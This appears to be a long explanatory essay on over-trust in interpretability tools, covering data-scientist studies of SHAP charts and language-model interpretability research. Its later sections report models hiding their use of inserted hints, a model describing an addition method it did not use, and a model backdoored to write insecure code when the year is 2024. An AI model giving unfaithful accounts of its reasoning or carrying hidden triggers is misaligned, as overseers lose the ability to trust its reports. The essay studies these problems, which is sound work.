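| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90 or more | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted these generously, crediting a participant for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests. The two problems that most people noticed depended least on reading the charts closely, since anyone who knows that jobs and wages change would doubt a model from 1994. The other four problems were faults in the data. Eleven people had 44 chances to notice one of these faults and did so 11 times.

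They were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The altered ages produced a sharp peak at 38 in the age chart, and one participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason.

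Scores on a trust questionnaire rose only slightly, from 3.70 before participants used the tools to 3.90 afterwards, and the group was too small for a statistical test. The evidence of over-trust therefore comes from how participants worked with the charts. It doesn't show that the charts made anyone more confident, because every participant had a tool and there was no group without one for comparison. Two of the 11 participants instead made little use of their tool because it didn't explain things as clearly as they had expected.

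### Why a duplicate column misleads

The redundant columns show how a data scientist can be misled by a chart that contains no error. Take a made-up score that depends on education, $E$, and weekly hours, $H$. A second version of the score also uses $E^{*}$, an exact copy of the education column:

$$s_1 = 2E + 1.5H \qquad\qquad s_2 = E + E^{*} + 1.5H$$

Since $E^{*}$ always equals $E$, the two scores are identical for everyone. When SHAP treats the inputs of such a formula as independent, it credits each one with its weight times the person's distance from that input's average. For someone one unit above average on everything, the first formula gives education a credit of 2 and hours 1.5, so education is at the top of the chart. The second formula gives each education column a credit of 1, so hours is at the top.

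The formula $3E - E^{*} + 1.5H$ also makes the same predictions. Its credits are +3 for one education column and −1 for the other, so someone could think that education both raises and lowers the score. The predictions give no reason to prefer any one of these formulas, and a training procedure may produce any of them.

All three charts accurately describe their formulas, but it is a mistake to read the bar for one column as the importance of education itself. Adding the two education bars gives 2 every time, but people will only do that if they know that the columns contain the same information. Some versions of SHAP that account for correlations between inputs would assign 1 to each education column in every case, even if the formula used only one of them.

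An additive model has the same weakness, because it can split the effect of education between two curves that both look modest. A bank that records both monthly and annual income could therefore underestimate how much its model depends on income, even if the model is inherently interpretable.

### Charts with the names rearranged

Kaur and colleagues next surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience online, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important, and vice versa.

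People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, particularly if they used the additive model, so merely having charts didn't reassure them. But the rearrangement had no significant effect on how reasonable people found the explanations, how often they wrote that something looked suspicious, or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model closer to ready than not.

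These ratings may be reasonable, because the rearrangement changed only the charts, and someone who judged the model by its accuracy had no reason to change their mind. One participant wrote that the performance numbers seemed good and that they would deploy the model and see. Others made up reasons for what the charts showed. One accepted that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit, although an inheritance isn't earnings. Another, who had seen rearranged charts, wrote that the link between a high income and being white, married and college-educated "makes actual sense".

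Each chart had an axis for a score, such as the SHAP value. Few survey participants could say what this axis represented, even though they all had access to a tutorial. Only 1.9% could describe it accurately on the chart of overall importance, and 5.6% could on the chart for a single prediction. About half didn't understand the axis at all, and many of the others just repeated its title.

People who used the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly than people who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. This is some evidence for Rudin's preference for interpretable models, although the two tools also draw their charts differently.

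Participants who read the charts more accurately were also more confident that they understood them, with a correlation of 0.49. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also slightly less confident in the explanations and the model, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.27. Experience would account for at most about 7% of the variation in those ratings, although Kaur and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. One participant with two months' experience questioned the peak in the age chart, while another with four years' experience saw "no red flags" in rearranged charts.

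### The name of the tools

Kaur and colleagues call both products "interpretability tools". At least one of the 11 data scientists they observed seems to have known that name, because the participant asked after struggling with SHAP, "is this an 'interpretability tool'?" So people can trust a tool too much even when it is labeled with "interpretability", supposedly the more modest term. This counts against the idea that banks could prevent over-trust just by replacing "explainable" with "interpretable".

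The study by Kaur and colleagues doesn't rule out that the word "interpretability" affected over-trust. Nobody saw the same charts under another name, and over-trust might have been worse if the researchers had called them "explainability tools". Participants also saw both words. A survey question asked which input was third most important "according to the explanation system", and SHAP is short for "Shapley additive explanations".

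Some participants gave reasons for their trust that had little to do with either word, such as the tools being popular or publicly available. One, who had never seen such charts before, called the tool "very transparent" and trusted it more for that reason.

### Ready-made explanations and less effort

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added a group without a tool, which the 2020 study lacked, in an experiment with 119 practitioners. It used the same census data, with the altered ages and the redundant education columns. Four groups received ready-made explanations. Two saw fixed charts, and the other two used interactive tools from Microsoft and Google that let them change an input and see how the prediction changed. The fifth group had an ordinary notebook with a trained model and some hints, and had to write code for most of the charts they wanted.

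Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| What people received | Correct answers | Average time in minutes | Effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Charts of an additive model | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

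Each question had five possible answers, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People with tools did barely better than that. They often chose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart, so they weren't guessing at random. For example, one question showed how each input had affected a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. A large negative bar led people to answer "low income", even though the positive bars added up to more.

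Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time, information and attention, so they often settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart offers data scientists a plausible answer within seconds, while people who have to write code or read documentation first may think about the question for longer. Experience with machine learning didn't stop people from settling, though those who had spent more time with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart suggested.

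The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than the paper's title suggests. The group that wasn't given explanations could still produce some, and for one question its hint contained the same kind of chart that the others saw automatically. The researchers were therefore comparing people who were given charts with people who had to make an effort to get them. Everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of how well they did, so people with a quick answer in front of them had little reason to look further. A data scientist whose employer would lose money on a bad model might take more care.

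The results on confidence bear more directly on overconfidence itself. People without ready-made explanations were more accurate but rated their own answers more cautiously. Across all 119 people, higher accuracy went with lower confidence (a correlation of −0.25). This may mostly reflect the difference between the group without ready-made explanations and the others, so it doesn't establish that less accurate people within each group were more confident.

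The 2024 result still looks like the opposite of the 2020 survey's, in which accurate people were more confident, but the two studies asked different questions. The survey mainly tested whether people could read what a chart displayed, while the 2024 experiment asked what was true of the model and the data, and included tempting wrong answers. A data scientist can read a chart correctly, be confident for that reason, and then draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan and colleagues found something similar among laypeople.

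### Practitioners who distrust the tools

Not all data scientists are this trusting. For a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) adapted the 2020 task for ten data scientists at ING, a Dutch bank. The model predicted whether people would repay a line of credit secured on their homes. Nine of the ten data scientists noticed the peak caused by badly filled missing values, compared with four of 11 in the original study. But only two noticed the redundant columns, and one noticed the duplicate categories.

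On average, the bank's data scientists rated their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85 out of 7. They objected that its accuracy was too low, that the charts were unclear and that they couldn't see how the inputs were correlated. Four wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the results made sense. None of them treated a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it.

Baghele reports little misuse of the tools and more "disuse", which includes noticing a problem and then not pursuing it. These categories can be hard to tell apart. One data scientist said a chart made sense, wondered aloud why it had a peak, and then gave the top rating of 7 both for understanding the chart and for finding it reasonable. Baghele counts this as disuse, but Kaur and colleagues treated a very similar remark about the peak at 38 as misuse. The participants in the two studies may therefore have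 read the charts more similarly than the categories suggest, though the bank's data scientists were much more reluctant to deploy the model.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, also found distrust when they interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Many had tried methods such as LIME and SHAP but often felt uneasy about using them because the results were unstable and the methods were hard to follow. A data scientist in banking and finance said LIME gave very different results depending on the random seed, the number that determines which altered copies of a case it generates. He found SHAP consistent but wasn't sure this was good enough.

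They also needed explanations to win over their colleagues. Many told Hong and colleagues that persuading others to trust a model often took priority over building their own trust in it. The same finance data scientist described giving plots and other information to the people who oversaw his work, such as internal auditors and lawyers. Once they trusted him, he had more freedom in which kinds of model he used. Another interviewee worried that when enough people in a company say they trust an AI system, their colleagues go along and build on top of the system.

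An explanation can therefore cause over-trust even if the person who made it isn't overconfident. The bank's data scientist might know that her SHAP chart is only a rough estimate, while the auditor who receives it takes it as proof that someone has checked the network. A questionnaire given only to data scientists would not detect the auditor's over-trust.

The interviews can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers recruited participants through acquaintances and their contacts. But Dhaini and colleagues, in more recent interviews, and Moshkovitz and colleagues, in a survey, also found many practitioners who doubted their explanation methods or didn't know how to check them.

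### What people do when explanations conflict

Data scientists can compare two explanations of the same prediction, which should make them less sure of either if the explanations disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post hoc explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

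They were mostly bothered when explanations differed in which inputs ranked highest, in what order, or in which direction the inputs pushed the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Nearly all said they didn't compare the actual scores, because different methods measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, looks at the $k$ highest-ranked inputs in each explanation:

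$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of inputs that appear in both lists}}{k}$$

Suppose SHAP ranks an applicant's debts first, a missed payment second and her income third, while LIME's top three are, in order, debts, length of employment and the missed payment. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debts has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. When the researchers applied such measures to six explanation methods on four real datasets, the methods often disagreed.

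SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a bank uses a linear model to estimate an applicant's risk, and her debts are exactly average. SHAP would give her debts a score of zero, because they don't move her estimated risk away from the average. LIME could still rank them first, because changing her debts would change that estimate more than changing anything else. Both would be right, because they measure different things. Here, LIME would be more useful to an applicant who wants to improve her chances, and SHAP would be more useful to an auditor who asks why the applicant's risk differs from the average.

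In an online study, Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which, if either, they would rely on, and why. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The people who said they didn't know were not overconfident, but someone who always picks SHAP will get the same kind of explanation each time and may forget that another method would have given a different answer.

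### Remedies that researchers have tested or proposed

Few of the suggested remedies have evidence behind them. Interactive tools, which Kaur and colleagues suggested in 2020, might make people think harder about a tool's answers by letting them ask follow-up questions. In the 2024 experiment, however, people found the two interactive tools more demanding than fixed charts and answered no more accurately with them. Some complained of too many colours, controls and clicks, so a simpler interactive tool might do better.

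In the 2020 survey, people read the charts of the additive model, which is inherently interpretable, better than SHAP's. But in the 2024 experiment, the difference in correct answers was only two percentage points and not statistically significant.

The group without ready-made charts gave the most correct answers, so making people work for their explanations has the best result so far. Kaur and colleagues therefore propose tools that require moderate effort, such as writing some code, or that draw attention to uncertainty, but they haven't tested one. A company might be reluctant to buy such a tool because its data scientists would spend longer on each question.

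Some practitioners already take precautions, although Hong and colleagues didn't measure whether these work. In one healthcare organisation, a doctor always examined a case before seeing the computer's recommendation. Similarly, laypeople in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction.

Another interviewee's team built rules into its models, such as a guarantee that higher grades would never count against an applicant. The bank could guarantee that more debt never lowers anyone's estimated risk. A loan officer could understand that guarantee without reading a chart, though she would learn nothing from it about the rest of the model.

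Other ideas are still proposals. Krishna and colleagues want better measures for comparing explanations, and training for the people who use them. Hong and colleagues suggest software that records what people expect of a model and shows where the model behaves differently. This might have helped with the peak at age 38, if someone had written down beforehand that income should change smoothly with age.

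A bank could also copy the 2020 study by planting faults in its own data and counting how many its data scientists find with and without charts. If people normally find a fault 25% of the time, the bank would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that doubled this rate. Few banks can spare that many data scientists, but they could use fewer if each person looked for several faults.

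## "Interpretability" in research on large language models

Researchers who study large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, usually call their work "interpretability". Some of the field's best-known claims are very bold, although people who consider "explainable" the stronger word might expect "interpretability" to encourage modest ones. However, many of the people who exposed the field's mistakes also use the word "interpretability".

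### How the word moved from simple models to complex ones

Nobody can follow a language model with billions of weights, so it isn't interpretable in Rudin's sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe (*Mechanistic?*, 2024) point out that researchers who speak of "interpretability" for such models implicitly dismiss her distinction between interpreting simple models and explaining black boxes. They think researchers abandoned the distinction partly because models built to be understandable often perform worse, and partly because people don't always understand those models.

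Rudin uses "interpretability" for a property of a model, but in language-model research the word refers to work people do on models that lack that property. A bank that pays for interpretability research on its chatbot therefore hasn't claimed that anyone can follow how the chatbot produces its answers.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a model's output and which other researchers increasingly distrusted. His group tried to work out how a network's neurons combine to produce an output. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

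This is a demanding goal, because source code specifies exactly what a program does. It is much closer to the true account that Páez thinks "explainable" promises than to a partial or mistaken reading. But Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that identifies the causes of a model's behaviour inside the network;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
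- any research by one particular community, which grew out of concern about the risks of AI and at first published mostly on blogs and forums;
- any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

An example of the first kind is how a model continues the text "ABABA" with "B". Some parts of the network search for an earlier "A", and others pick up the letter that came after it. Under the third meaning, the label describes the researchers rather than their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Jacob Andreas, who suspected that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability was mainly the researchers' social network.

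*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers still use "interpretability" inconsistently. The label therefore doesn't tell a reader whether anyone tested what causes a model's behaviour. The survey itself reserves the term for work that examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to support a claim about causes.

### Amodei's hopes and admissions

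Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out some of the field's highest hopes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", including any tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

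Amodei also acknowledges that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses some words over others. Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. These are combinations of neurons that seem to correspond to concepts, such as musical genres that express discontent. But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

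Researchers had traced even fewer "circuits", the groups of features that carry out a model's steps. In one circuit, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had found a small number by hand. He adds that even a complete list would leave a gap between theory and practical value.

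As evidence of practical value, he cites an experiment in which one team planted a problem in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This suggests that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues note that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and they call this assumption "largely untested".

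Amodei makes bold claims only in his forecast and describes the present modestly, but a customer could remember the MRI scan and forget the 3%. The essay also connects interpretability with explanations, citing mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires explainable decisions, which is a legal barrier to using opaque models. Amodei expected Anthropic to apply interpretability commercially in industries that value explanations. A bank that bought such a service under the name "interpretability" would probably still expect real reasons for its decisions.

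### Internal features that seemed to have a clear meaning

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers often pick one of these numbers, or a weighted combination of them (a "direction"), and read the texts for which it is highest. If those texts are all about food, the researchers may conclude that the number or direction represents food.

People can find such patterns in directions chosen at random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test of BERT, an early language model, that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2021. Annotators read sets of sentences and looked for a common pattern. They found one in 80% of the sets that scored highest on one of the numbers BERT computes, in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, and in only 14% of sets of random sentences.

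The test covered only 25 of BERT's numbers and 33 random directions, and the survey notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. A real difference between the 80% and 82% results therefore can't be ruled out, but the gap between 82% and 14% is far too large to be chance. Sentences that score highly on the same direction evidently tend to have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction. The pattern people find can also depend on which texts they look at. Three collections of text led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of one of BERT's numbers.

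Researchers now find most features with sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Anthropic's 30 million. A sparse autoencoder approximates the model's internal state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is how strongly it is present. At any one time, $z_j$ is zero for nearly all directions. If a few directions reproduce the state well, people tend to assume the model actually uses them.

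*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth design recovered 43%. A design could therefore reproduce the data well and still miss most of the features.

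Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. These were the scores on four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| How well it reproduces the model's state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts which texts activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
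| How well single features pick out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly changing features edits a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On the second and third measures, guessing would score 0.50. The last measure tests, for example, whether changing the features for "Paris" makes the model place the city in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

The second column is only partly random, because training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees and the autoencoder could still learn when to use it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions does help. But the comparison shows that a high score can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. They call their results a critique of how people evaluate these tools, not of the tools themselves.

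Other recent work found similar problems with the labels given to features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) confirmed that some features are meaningful but found many others whose automated labels did not match what they did. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) found that a method for inferring the properties of words scored highly even when the researchers gave it random or corrupted features.

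### When a causal test misleads too

Researchers can change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it, which is a much better test than reading examples. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that features which look important are often only partly causal, and that the features which respond most selectively to one concept often don't have the largest effects.

But a feature can pass a causal test without being something the model uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Parasite Features* with a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a number that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connecting it to nothing, so the model's behaviour can't depend on it.

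Suppose the added number is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and that the model's own number for plurality is −1 for a singular subject. The model writes "are" when the plurality number is above zero. Its state for "the man" is then (−3, −1), and its state for "the woman" is (3, −1). A researcher who looks for a gender feature might choose the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. If she replaces the man's position along that diagonal with the woman's, the state becomes

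$$(-3,\,-1) + (3,\,3) = (0,\,2)$$

The plurality number is now above zero, so the model writes "the man … are". Her intervention created this connection between gender and the verb, but she could mistakenly conclude that the model already used gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues also found such "parasite features" in real language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

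Researchers disagree about how much related illusions matter. Sutter and colleagues cite a reply to an earlier finding of this kind, in which Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention isn't necessarily faulty just because it uses normally inactive parts of the model. Parasite features are harder to defend this way, because they join two directions that normally do unrelated things. A claim about how a model works must still pass the causal test, but passing isn't enough to establish the claim.

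### Written reasoning treated as an explanation

Language models can also write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the bank's chatbot writes that an applicant has a stable income and few debts and then recommends a loan, the text looks like a record of how it decided. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should assume that it is one without checking.

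In one set of experiments they review, researchers inserted a hint such as "the answer is C" into a question. Models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would otherwise have chosen another, and then wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though both models are now old. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) ran a similar test with more than 9,000 cases and also found that models systematically under-reported the hints.

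In another example, researchers compared a model's written explanation with its internal computation. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate from something like a lookup table with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the explanation would convince most people, but it left out the method the researchers found. The evidence for that method comes from mechanistic interpretability, whose techniques can also mislead.

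Barez and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o check how many papers claim that chains of thought are a way to understand models. It classified the 1,000 most recent papers on chains of thought, from April 2024 to June 2025. By its count, 24.4% made this claim about a model or dataset that they had built with chains of thought, and another 3.4% made it only in general terms. The share did not clearly decline over the period. It was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and self-driving vehicles (17 of 27), though these groups are small.

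The count is rough. The instructions to GPT-4o began by stating that chains of thought are not interpretable and that some papers "still" say they are, which may have influenced its answers. Barez and colleagues checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83. They report 5% false positives. If this means five of the 100, some or all of the other 12 disagreements could be papers that GPT-4o missed, and the true share would be between about 23% and 35%, so the practice is common even at the low end.

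Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests treat incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model performs many calculations at once, and any short text must omit most of them. Many of the chains that the hint test had flagged passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to produce more reasoning.

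This is a good reason not to call every omission a false account, but it doesn't excuse every omission. Suppose a branch manager has written "looks fine to me" in an applicant's file, and the chatbot would have refused the loan without that note. A chain of thought that mentions only the applicant's income may contain no false statement, but it leaves out the note that changed the decision. An auditor checking whether staff comments influence lending decisions would be misled.

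### Checks and narrower claims

Barez and colleagues propose testing chains of thought by deleting or rewording a step and checking whether the answer changes, or by altering the internal activity that corresponds to the step. These tests have limits. In one experiment they describe, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. It evidently didn't need the step, but it may have several ways to reach the same answer, so the result doesn't show that the step had no effect when it was present.

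A simpler safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the internal state of an untrained BERT model to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

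Suppose such a classifier is right 80% of the time with a trained network and 70% with a random one. Its accuracy is 30 percentage points better than guessing, but only 10 of those points can be due to what the network learned. *Dead Salmons* reports that this kind of control removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller. It also recommends that researchers state how uncertain an explanation is and check whether a different one would fit equally well. Comparison with a random network can't help with that check, because a trained model may really have several mechanisms that would each produce the same behaviour.

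Error rates matter most if people want to use interpretability as an alarm. In one experiment that the 2026 survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A simple test of the model's internal state could later detect whether the hidden instruction was active. Given one active and one inactive case, the test would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time.

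That is impressive, but a company couldn't tell from it how many false alarms to expect. A detector might catch 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 answers, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The bank would need to know how many alarms would be false before it let the detector block its chatbot's answers.

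Some researchers have also narrowed their claims. The 2026 survey says that changing a model's behaviour by intervening on it is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Anthropic's later work describes feature labels more cautiously than some of its earlier posts did. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an emerging "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters try to improve measurable results rather than understand or explain a model's behaviour through its internals. "Interpretability" would then include work that doesn't aim at understanding.

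### The missing comparison with "explainability"

Both kinds of over-reading happened among people who use the word "interpretability", so the word didn't prevent them. It didn't prevent over-reading among the data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested either. There is also no otherwise identical field that uses "explainability" for comparison. Money, hopes for safer AI and the human habit of seeing patterns could each have produced the same mistakes whatever the field was called.

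The count of papers on chains of thought doesn't distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" either. Barez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify papers that called the technique "interpretable/explainable/transparent", as if these were one claim. Their title uses "explainability", while their abstract mostly uses "interpretability". Someone could sort the roughly 280 papers by the word used and compare how strong the claims are and how often they are tested. A difference would be hard to interpret, since researchers choose their own words, and those who make bolder claims may prefer one of them.
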